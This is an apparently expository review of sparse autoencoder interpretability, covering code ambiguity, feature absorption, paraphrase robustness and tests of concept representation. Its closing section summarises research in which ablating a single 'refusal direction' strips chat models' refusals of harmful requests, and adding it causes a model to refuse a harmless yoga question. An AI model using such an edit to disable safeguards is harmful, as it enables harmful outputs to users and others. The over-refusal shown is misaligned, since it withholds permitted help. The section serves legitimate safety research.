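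Yet each of these directions would easily pass a test of representation. If we picked one token with a given concept and one without it, the token with the concept would have the larger projection more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier with almost perfect separation can still be useless for listing which concepts were active on a token, because 10,000 concepts are inactive for every active one.

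### Noise and imperfect reconstruction

So far the codes have rebuilt the hidden vector exactly. Real ones don't, which causes errors even where an exact code would be unique.

Suppose only one concept is active at a time in the plane, so every noiseless token lies on one of the three lines. A token with French in the amount 1 lies at $(1,0)$. Noise of length 0.4 in the wrong direction can move it closer to the law line than to the French line, and the best one-feature code would then use law instead of French.

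RIP limits this kind of error. If two codes with at most $k$ features each come within $\epsilon$ of the same vector, then the vectors they produce are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and so

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, the two codes must be nearly the same. But the reconstructions that Templeton and colleagues obtained for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which for a vector of length 1 is an $\epsilon$ of about 0.59. Even with a good dictionary ($\delta = 0.4$), the two codes could then be up to 1.5 apart. Two codes of length 1 with no features in common are only 1.41 apart, so at this level of error the RIP guarantee doesn't rule out completely different explanations, though such different codes may not exist for a typical token.

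### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

An SAE can also go wrong when the code is unique and there is no noise, because its encoder is too simple to find it. The difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best available codes is the *amortisation gap*. (To amortise here means to train one network to solve all cases quickly, rather than solving each separately.)

Our example has such a gap even when only one concept is active at a time and anyone looking at the plot could tell which line a token is on. A ReLU feature's score is a weighted sum of the two numbers in $h$ plus an offset. The law feature shouldn't fire on French or cooking tokens, whatever their amounts, so its score must be zero or negative along both axes. The law direction is the sum of the other two directions divided by √2, so the score can't be positive on legal tokens either, and the law feature never fires.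 TopK with $k=1$ avoids this particular problem because it compares features with one another, and the law feature has the largest projection on legal tokens.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version for ReLU encoders. They assume that two or more features can be active at once, that there are more features than dimensions, and that the dictionary satisfies RIP, so that the right code can in principle be found. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

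1. When only French is active, its score must equal its amount and every other score must be zero or negative.
2. When French and cooking are active together, their effects on every score add up. If French lowered the cooking score at all, the cooking activation would come out too small on French recipes. So French must have exactly no effect on the cooking score, and the same goes for every other pair.
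3. The scores would then be an exact copy of the code, with as many independent values as there are features. But the encoder computes them from a hidden vector with fewer dimensions than that, which is impossible.

O'Neill and colleagues explain that this worst-case result concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code and is compatible with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders succeed with high probability on typical codes. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders that refine their answer over several steps. Still, Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe barely increases the number of features it can read in the worst case. A transformer isn't limited in this way because it has many layers, and Vompa infers that language models could pack features more densely than a standard SAE encoder can read.

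To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated vectors of 8 numbers from 16 features, with 3 active at a time. They first trained the encoders on the correct codes. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an average correlation with the true amounts about 0.1 higher than a standard SAE encoder. In another test, they fixed the dictionary at its true values and trained only the encoder. The larger networks again did better than the SAE, by nearly 10%, and optimising each code separately did best. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

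The scores are harder to interpret than the differences between them. Even the best method with the true dictionary reached only about 0.75. The true amounts could be negative, which a ReLU feature can't represent, and this probably lowered the scores of every ReLU encoder. O'Neill and colleagues also used a fairly basic form of per-token optimisation and left TopK and JumpReLU encoders to future work.

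The discussion above covers encoder error when the dictionary is correct. When an SAE learns its own dictionary, wrong directions can matter more than encoder error, as the synthetic tests in the previous section showed.

### How well codes agree between training runs

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. Their Theorem 3.2 states that there is a dictionary for which any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately, stays within the same limit on the number of active features, and activates different features on some inputs.

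The proof is a larger version of the French recipe example. All the directions in the dictionary lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. The first $k$ are perpendicular to one another, and two more lie in the plane of the last two of these, tilted towards each other. Any vector in the subspace has one code that uses the perpendicular pair and another that uses the tilted pair. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. It does not show that real SAEs have this problem, because the dictionary was built to produce it. Nelson and colleagues describe the underlying point as well known in sparse coding.

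Their measurements are more informative. They trained several SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and matched features between each pair of runs by the similarity of their directions. For each input, they divided the number of matched features that fired in both runs by the number that fired in either. They then replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, kept the same learned dictionaries, and repeated the comparison.

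The synthetic data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and no noise. The amounts could be negative, so the relevant SAE is AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ scores largest in absolute value. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.935 between runs, but the sets of firing features overlapped by only 0.487, or about 26 shared features if each run has 40 active. With the per-token solver, the overlap was 0.914, or about 38 of 40. The dictionaries were evidently good enough to give consistent codes, but the encoders failed to find those codes. An encoder with five refinement steps, trained with an extra penalty on poorly separated directions, raised the overlap to 0.997.

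The results for a real language model look quite different. These are for the small model Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 4,096 features, 40 of them active on each token:

| SAE | Average cosine of directions | Overlap of firing features, encoder | Overlap of firing features, per-token solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK with separation penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
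| Same, with multi-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

For the standard TopK SAE, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 features firing on a token had a matching feature that also fired in the other run. The solver's codes were less consistent between runs than the encoder's in every row. The multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the least consistent codes.

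Several things could explain the reversal. The dictionaries differ more between runs than the synthetic ones did, and a solver may be very sensitive to small differences in direction. The hidden vectors may not be exact sparse sums, in which case the solver uses some of its 40 features to fit the remainder. Two encoders trained on the same data may also share biases that make them agree even when they are wrong. Lower agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a solver is less accurate, and nobody knows the true codes for Pythia.

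One comparison in the table suggests that ambiguity in the dictionary plays a part. The separation penalty raised the solver's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, even though the directions became slightly less consistent. This is the expected effect, because better-separated directions leave fewer combinations that can substitute for one another.

Nelson and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could detect known concepts from the features of these four SAEs. Accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four. So an SAE can do equally well on a test over many texts whether its codes overlap between runs by 0.38 or by 0.63. A good score on such a test therefore gives little information about the code for any one token.

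### When codes become nearly unique

Checking RIP for a learned dictionary would mean checking every possible combination of features. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate version that needs to hold only for combinations that occur in the data, namely all the features that are active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. They prove that two SAEs trained on the same data have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign, under these conditions:

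- Both reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most $\epsilon$.
- Both dictionaries satisfy the approximate RIP.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The amounts within each combination vary enough to fill out a region rather than lie on a thin slice.

The remaining differences shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. (The last condition is stronger than in the original paper. After acceptance, the team formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and found that their first version of it was too weak.)

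The approximate RIP can be measured, and Pythia's dictionaries do fairly well on average. Nelson and colleagues take the 80 features with the largest scores on a token and calculate how far their directions are from perpendicular. On this measure, perpendicular directions would get 0, our three directions in the plane get 0.67, and random directions in 768 dimensions would get about 0.10. The standard TopK dictionary gets 0.183, and the one with the separation penalty gets 0.114.

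But because the score is an average, a value of 0.114 is compatible with a few features on the token being completely ambiguous while the rest are clear. If some combination of the 80 directions cancelled out completely, as $d_1 + d_2 - \sqrt2\,d_3$ does, it would add only about 0.0125 to the score. Reconstruction error is also well above zero. The theorem is about two SAEs agreeing on the kind of data they were trained on, and Nelson and colleagues say they can't claim to have recovered the true features or that the result extends to other data.

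Another approach is to ask an easier question, which is how much each concept changes between two texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of texts and decomposes the difference between their hidden vectors, where everything the two texts share cancels out. If the number of concepts that vary within at least one pair is no greater than the number of dimensions, and the directions of those concepts are linearly independent, the difference determines how much each of them changed.

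Suppose we pair our token at $(2,1)$ with a version at $(2,0)$, and know that only French and cooking can vary between them. The difference is $(0,1)$, so cooking must have gone up by 1. If law could vary too, French might have gone down by 1 and law up by √2. The method depends on choosing pairs that limit what can change, and it recovers the change between two inputs rather than the full code of either.

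### The same problem in psychological testing

Psychologists ran into a similar difficulty about a century ago. Factor analysis explains the correlations between test scores in terms of a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. A factor's *loadings* describe how strongly each test depends on it, and a person's *factor score* is how much of the factor that person has. Loadings correspond to feature directions, and factor scores correspond to feature activations.

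As Beauducel and Hilger (2019), in *Score Predictor Factor Analysis*, explain, individual factor scores remain indeterminate even when all the parameters of the model are identified. There are more unknowns than measurements for each person, since every test has an error of its own in addition to the common factors. *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* gives the solution as a sum of two parts:

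$$F = \Phi\Lambda'\Sigma^{-1}x + Bg$$

Here $x$ holds the test scores, $\Lambda$ the loadings, $\Phi$ the factor covariances and $\Sigma$ the test covariances. The test scores determine the first term. The second term contains variables $g$ that are uncorrelated with the tests, and any suitable choice of $g$ fits the model equally well.

The standard measure of how much this matters comes from a 1955 paper by Louis Guttman. For a single factor, let $\rho^2$ be the share of its variance that the tests can predict. Reversing the sign of the unpredictable part gives another set of scores that fits equally well. Its correlation with the original set is

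$$\rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

If three tests each correlate 0.5 with the factor, $\rho^2$ is 0.5, and two sets of factor scores can both fit the model perfectly while being uncorrelated with each other. With 27 such tests, $\rho^2$ rises to 0.9 and the lowest possible correlation between the two sets rises to 0.8. Adding tests reduces the ambiguity much as adding dimensions does for sparse codes. But ordinary factor analysis doesn't assume that most factors are absent from most people, so it lacks the sparsity that can make a code exactly unique.

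According to Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's*, researchers discussed factor indeterminacy widely in the late 1920s and early 1930s, then had much the same debate decades later. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that few textbooks mention it and that many researchers still don't know about it. It matters most when someone uses the scores to make decisions about individuals. Beauducel and Hilger give the examples of selecting people for a job and choosing a treatment for a patient.

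If we specify a prior distribution for the factors, each person's test results determine an expected score, provided there are enough tests of a suitable kind. We used this approach to calculate the probability of 0.82 for the token at $(2,1)$. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* (2018), following Bartholomew and Knott, holds that the problem disappears with a full probability model of this kind. But two people with identical test results get the same expected score, even if one has more of the ability than the other.

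## How reliably autoencoder features fire

Feature activations can be wrong because codes are ambiguous in principle and encoders are simple, but theory doesn't predict how often this happens in language models. The error rate is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the concepts active in a model on each token. Researchers have had to rely on concepts that are obviously present or absent, comparisons between similar texts, or synthetic data.

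### Why a feature can miss obvious cases

An SAE feature labelled "starts with S" might fire on "sun", "seven" and "silver" but fail to fire on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this failure absorption and traces it to the pressure for sparsity in SAE training.

To see how it works, suppose the model represents "starts with S" by the direction $d_S$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $d_{\text{short}}$, each in the amount 1. If we ignore everything else about the words, the hidden vector for "sun" is $d_S$ and the one for "short" is $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$. Two different dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly:

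| Dictionary | Code for "sun" | Code for "short" | Sum of activations on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $d_S$ and $(d_S + d_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$ | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary, for the following reasons:

1. The word "short" always starts with S, so the first dictionary always needs two features for it.
2. An SAE can avoid this by tilting the direction of the "short" feature towards $d_S$, so that this one feature supplies both parts of the vector.
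3. If the S feature also fired on "short", the reconstruction would contain too much of $d_S$. Its activation there therefore has to be zero.
4. The encoder can arrange this by scoring the S feature as $h \cdot (d_S - d_{\text{short}})$, which is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

The reconstruction is still perfect and the sparsity penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a whole range of partly absorbing SAEs. If $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the expected L1 penalty from these two features is

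$$p_{\text{short}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability that a token is "short" and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it is another S word. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, and the reconstruction error stays at zero. (Their proof lets the second direction grow longer. If it has to stay at length one, as in the table, the penalty falls by less but still falls.)

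TopK SAEs don't have this penalty, but their training also favors absorption. Using one feature for "short" instead of two leaves room for another feature among the $k$, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

They also produced it in a small experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of examples, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE still learned the right direction for the more general feature, but that feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. It therefore missed one in five of its cases and had no false firings.

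Sometimes absorption is only partial. Chanin and colleagues varied the amount of the general feature and measured its activation. On its own, the general feature had an activation of 1. When the specific feature was also present, the general feature's activation was 0.22 for a true amount of 1, and zero for a true amount of 0.75. So a weak activation doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is only weakly present.

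### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, using a concept that anyone can check: the first letter of a word. They gave the model prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and took the hidden vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled hidden vectors. They then picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's and checked whether it fired on words starting with that letter.

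One S feature, from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so this score could mean that the feature never fired wrongly but missed about 32% of S words, that it missed none but about 32% of its firings were wrong, or something in between. Gemma Scope SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low sensitivity. The pattern tended to reverse in SAEs with many active features, and no SAE matched the probe.

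This S feature did not fire on "short", but a feature for the word "short" did. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's cosine. But its activation was about five times as large as the S feature's usual activation, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S feature usually does.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used that contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's score for the letter S, relative to its average score for other letters, by more than 6 units. Every other feature had an effect well below 0.5. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

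The hidden vector therefore still carried "starts with S", and the model used it to answer. Because the sparse code missed this information, someone who looked only at the S feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser codes. The measure of absorption is conservative because it counts a miss only if the probe classifies the word correctly, none of the main features for that letter fires, and a single other feature clearly accounts for the model's answer. The measure stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt.

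First letters are an unusually clean example because "short" always starts with S, while most concepts overlap less consistently. In another small experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation still fell to 0.67 when both were present. But the general feature always fired in that case, so it's hard to say how often absorption causes complete misses for concepts such as French or deception.

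### New texts like a feature's own examples

Most features have no labelled data to test them on, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested them on generated text. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, mostly those with the strongest activations, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which it fired. They gave GPT-4.1-mini only the examples, not a description of the feature, so a poor description couldn't cause a low score.

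The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of the features evaluated, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Most of these features did well, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples, Tian and colleagues had people rate 62 passages on which a feature had failed to fire, mixed with real examples and unrelated passages, without telling them which was which. The raters called 79% of the 62 passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The check was small, and at least one rater was a co-author of the study, but it suggests that most of the failures were real.

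The more serious limitation is that the test excluded many features. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which ruled out the rarest ones. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues cut them down to short passages. This condition removed 51% of the remaining features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in those with about a million. The features that passed are probably simpler than average.

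This second filter raised average sensitivity across 112 other SAEs from 0.83 to 0.98. Neither figure is quite right for features in general, because the lower one includes, as failures, cases where a feature needs more context than a short passage provides, and the higher one leaves out many features that people might want to use.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Seven types of SAE showed a similar pattern. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the pattern remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire.

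This test could easily miss absorption. The S feature doesn't fire on "short", so its examples would never highlight that word. GPT-4.1-mini would write passages with S words like those in the examples, and few of the passages would depend on "short". The test also doesn't measure precision, so a feature could fire on every new passage and on a lot of unrelated text.

### Paraphrases and the cutoff

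In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, which is old and very small by current standards, using three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, the number of features that may fire at once. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the original meaning.

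Common features almost always fired again. Rare features, meaning those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were much less reliable, and a larger $k$ made them worse:

| Features allowed to fire ($k$) | Share of rare-feature firings that survived a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so anyone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would have picked a less reliable one.

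TopK keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features, so a feature can stop firing because another feature's score rises. Suppose $k = 3$ and the highest scores on a text are 5.0, 3.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The French feature is third, with 1.1, so it fires. Its margin, the distance between its score and the best rejected score, is only 0.1. If a paraphrase raises the fourth score to 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the French feature drops out.

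A larger $k$ includes features with lower scores, which are closer together. The gap between the last selected feature and the first rejected one was below 0.01 on 10% of texts with $k = 32$ and on 54% with $k = 128$. Features closer to the cutoff were also more likely to drop out. In the closest eighth of cases, 94% did, compared with 0.6% in the farthest eighth. The figures near the cutoff may be too high, because the breakdown seems to include features that TopK selected but that never fired, since their scores were zero or below.

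JumpReLU SAEs show a similar pattern near their thresholds. Huang and colleagues checked 9,174 firings in a public Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B:

| Distance above the feature's threshold | Share of firings lost in the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 62% |
| 0.2 to 0.55 | 48% |
| 0.55 to 1.4 | 29% |
| 1.4 to 3.1 | 11% |
| 3.1 to 7.6 | 4% |
| Above 7.6 | 1.5% |

Overall, paraphrasing removed about 24% of the firings. A firing far above the threshold is much more likely to survive a change of wording than one just over it, so anyone with the scores can use them to judge how robust a firing is to paraphrasing.

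These figures are not direct measures of error rates for single tokens. Huang and colleagues averaged the hidden vectors over each whole text before applying the SAE, which may weaken features that fire strongly on only one word. Some features track particular words or grammar and should stop firing when the wording changes. The levels are also uncertain. For the largest SAE with $k = 128$, the share for rare features was 0.585 on the original 148 pairs of texts and 0.467 on a second set of 1,712 pairs. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case, since the same share was above 0.9 for the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, even with $k = 128$.

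Even when a feature fires again on a paraphrase, this may be only weak evidence that it tracks the text's meaning. In one check, rare features that had fired on a text fired again on 69% of its paraphrases, but also on 45% of the paraphrases of other texts.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On the second set of texts, this raised the share for rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. But on Gemma 2 9B, the share fell slightly.

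### Whether it helps to let more features fire

These results seem to conflict. Chanin and colleagues found that letting more features fire raises sensitivity, and Tian and colleagues found the same. But Huang and colleagues found that it lowers sensitivity.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. The first-letter test measures how many of all the words beginning with S a feature fires on, while the paraphrase test measures how often a feature that fired on a text fires again when the text is paraphrased.

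Suppose a French feature fires on 60 out of 100 French texts with a small $k$, always with a high score. With a larger $k$, it fires on 80 of them, and also on 30 English texts. Its sensitivity to French rises from 60% to 80%. But the new firings are all close to the cutoff, so many of them will disappear when the texts are paraphrased, lowering the share of all firings that survive. Tian and colleagues mostly used a feature's strongest examples, so their test would barely detect these weak firings.

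On this reading, the larger $k$ catches more real cases but also produces more firings that depend on the exact wording. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have run both tests on the same SAEs.

### Features that disappear when concepts combine

If features worked like a list of properties, a yellow shovel would have all the features of a shovel, plus those for yellow. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding up to five adjectives to the noun in sentences like "This is a shovel", using 200 nouns. The researchers counted how many of the features that fired on the noun alone stopped firing on it once it had adjectives.

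Adding adjectives typically removed 20% to 60% of the noun's features. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and in the deeper layers it alone removed about half of them. Results were broadly similar across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and across several types of SAE. TopK SAEs were almost bound to fail this test, because any new feature has to replace an old one, but JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs don't have that restriction.

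The researchers considered two explanations and found both insufficient. One was absorption, in which a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" replaces the general one. But the SAEs for Gemma 3 lost features about as often as other SAEs, even though they use Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to work on its own and is known to reduce absorption. The other explanation was interference from the added concepts. Adding random feature directions to the hidden vectors caused comparable losses in some layers, but it didn't reproduce how losses grew with depth.

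In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active at an earlier layer scored close to zero on the noun, and few scored strongly negative. So adding "yellow" usually left the shovel features with too little support to fire, rather than strongly suppressing them.

Unlike the first-letter test, this experiment has no independent check on what the model still represents, so when a feature stops firing, the cause could be a fault in the code or a real change in the model. The hidden vector for "shovel" changes when "yellow" comes before it, and the model may represent a yellow shovel differently. Some of these losses are probably correct. For example, a feature for nouns that come straight after "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes in between.

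This is still a problem for anyone who reads codes as lists of concepts, because a missing shovel feature doesn't show that the model has stopped treating the object as a shovel.

### Synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data removes this uncertainty because researchers decide which features are present. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features. They tried to make the data resemble a language model's. A few features were common and many were rare, some tended to occur together, and some specific features occurred only when a more general one did. About 34 features were present at a time.

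They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million of these vectors. They then matched each SAE feature to the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the SAE feature's firings tracked the true feature.

The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes on the most frequent features averaged 0.974. A feature at 0.88 might, for example, miss 12% of its cases and be wrong in 12% of its firings. These SAEs did much better than those in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic experiments, perhaps partly because the latter had far less training data.

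But the 0.88 is an average over the SAE's features, not over the concepts in the data. With 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts had no matching feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs too small on purpose because they expect language models to have more concepts than any SAE has features. If that's right, a concept can be active on a token even when the dictionary has no feature for it.

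As in the first-letter test, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity and lower precision. The data here contain no ambiguous words or faulty labels, so the trade-off doesn't depend on them.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the amounts of each feature more variable, every type of SAE learned more accurate directions but fired less accurately. They attribute this to large amounts making a direction easier to find, while small amounts are hard to distinguish from interference. An SAE could therefore become better evidence that a concept has a direction while getting worse at detecting the concept in individual inputs.

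Good reconstruction wasn't a reliable sign of accurate firings either. SAEs that used matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, had the lowest reconstruction error but poor F1 scores. With more superposition, their reconstruction improved while their directions and firings got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors.

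The benchmark favours SAEs in one important way, because every concept really is a single direction and every vector is a sparse sum. But nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they correlate, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess these settings. The F1 of 0.88 is therefore neither an estimate nor a strict upper limit for models like Gemma or Claude.

### Random and systematic errors

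Whether these errors matter depends partly on whether they average out. An SAE always gives the same code for the same hidden vector, so its errors are not strictly random. But some are effectively random for a given comparison because they are unrelated to the differences being compared. Others are systematic and consistently affect the same kinds of input.

Suppose S words make up 10% of the words in two collections of text. If the S feature misses a random 20% of them, it fires on 8% of the words in each collection, and comparing the two still correctly shows no difference. Now suppose it misses only the word "short", and the second collection consists of reviews of short films. If "short" makes up 1% of the S words in the first collection and 20% in the second, the feature fires on 9.9% of the words in the first and 8% in the second. This difference is entirely an error, and more text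 from the same sources would make it look more certain.

Absorption is systematic, since it affects particular words and training favours it. A different SAE may still help, because Chanin and colleagues found that the affected letters varied widely between SAEs.

False firings can also be systematic. In the synthetic data, stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated concepts into a single feature. If a feature for French text also partly represented cooking for this reason, it would repeatedly fire on English recipes.

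Errors near a cutoff look more random, since a small change of wording can reverse them. But they affect rare features more than common ones, and in a TopK SAE they also depend on what else is in the text, so a comparison between complicated and simple texts could be misleading.

The results of Tian and colleagues also suggest that misses are concentrated in certain features. If each of the 1,347 features had the same 86% chance of firing on each of its ten new passages, about 10 features would have fired on half or fewer by chance, and almost certainly none on a fifth or fewer. In fact, 82 fired on half or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The test may explain some of this, because a single request produced all ten passages for a feature and they could share a flaw. Tian and colleagues suspect this for three of the eight interpretable features that never fired on the new passages. Even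 so, a good average for an SAE doesn't guarantee that a particular feature is reliable.

An easy way to tell the two kinds of error apart is to reword a text several times. If a feature fires on some versions and not on others, its score is probably near the cutoff, and averaging over the versions will help. If it fires on none of them, either the concept is absent or the feature systematically misses it, and further rewording can't show which.

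## Claims that a model represents a concept

In the weakest sense, a model represents French if French text differs from other text along some direction. Researchers often mean more than that, so we distinguish three versions of the claim. Each concerns a unit vector $d$ and a large collection of texts.

| Version | What it says | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Projections on $d$ are larger when the concept is present. | Compare $h \cdot d$ on labelled texts that played no part in choosing $d$. |
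| Steerable | Adding $d$ makes the model behave as if the concept were present. | Replace $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ and compare the outputs. |
| Used | The model's normal behaviour depends on the part of $h$ that lies along $d$. | Replace $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ and compare the outputs. |

None of these tests use feature activations, so someone with a good direction can run all three without an encoder. Other features still interfere with each projection, but the earlier calculation for Gemma 2 2B showed that this interference hardly matters when comparing tokens with and without a concept over many inputs.

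The test of use needs a control because it removes the interference along with the concept. For example, removing the cooking direction from the token at $(2,1)$ in the plane leaves $(2,0)$. If the token came from a French legal text, this also removes part of its representation of law. That would be misleading on a single token, but over many texts it would show up as worse performance on legal texts, which have nothing to do with cooking.

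A direction can be readable without being used. Suppose two of the numbers in the hidden vector are always equal and both are large on French text, but later layers take in only the second. The first number identifies French perfectly, and changing it has no effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves hidden vectors in a way that they never vary naturally, data on natural inputs can't determine its effect. Guo and colleagues also removed single features from four language models and tried to predict whether the correct answer would become more or less likely. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure its sensitivity to small changes, were right in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect. Predictions from how the feature's projection varied with the answer were right in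 only 17% to 35%. (Many of the latter were predictions of no change, which counted as wrong.)

Steering along a direction can also change a model's output when the model doesn't use that direction itself. For example, adding a large vector that directly raises the scores of French words would produce French replies, even if the model normally chose its language in some other way.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

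The best-known SAE feature fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found it in a 34-million-feature dictionary trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the concept of the bridge on about 1,000 of the feature's firings. When the feature fired strongly, the text always matched well. Some weaker firings were on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature also fired on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the direction is readable, though nobody measured how many mentions of the bridge the feature missed.

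To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature's activation at ten times its natural maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result barely depends on the code being right, because the intervention raises the activation by nine to ten times that maximum, whatever its original value.

But such a large change doesn't show whether Claude normally uses the direction to answer questions about the bridge. To find out, we would want to test whether removing the direction makes those answers worse without affecting answers about other landmarks.

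Templeton and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses a feature, in this case one for errors in code. The feature fired on misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When they held it at a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. At a large negative value, the model predicted what faulty code would have output without the bug. This suggests that the model uses the feature's direction to register bugs, although they reported only a few examples, and setting a feature to a large negative value does more than remove it.

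These methods are much better at showing that a model represents a concept than at showing that it doesn't. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others with directions the SAE missed, or with combinations of more general features.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used neither a dictionary nor a code. They studied 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and gave each one 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then subtracted one average hidden vector from the other:

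$$r = \text{mean of } h \text{ on harmful prompts} - \text{mean of } h \text{ on harmless prompts}$$

They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. They then chose the resulting vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

This works despite interference because averaging reduces the noise. If unrelated features add random noise with standard deviation $s$ to each projection, the difference between two averages of 128 projections has noise with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2/128} = s/8$. More prompts would reduce it further.

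Arditi and colleagues then removed the direction at every layer and token, and the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. In one test, they built an equivalent change into the model's weights, and the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B carried out rose from 7% to 79%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the edit had not broken the models. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

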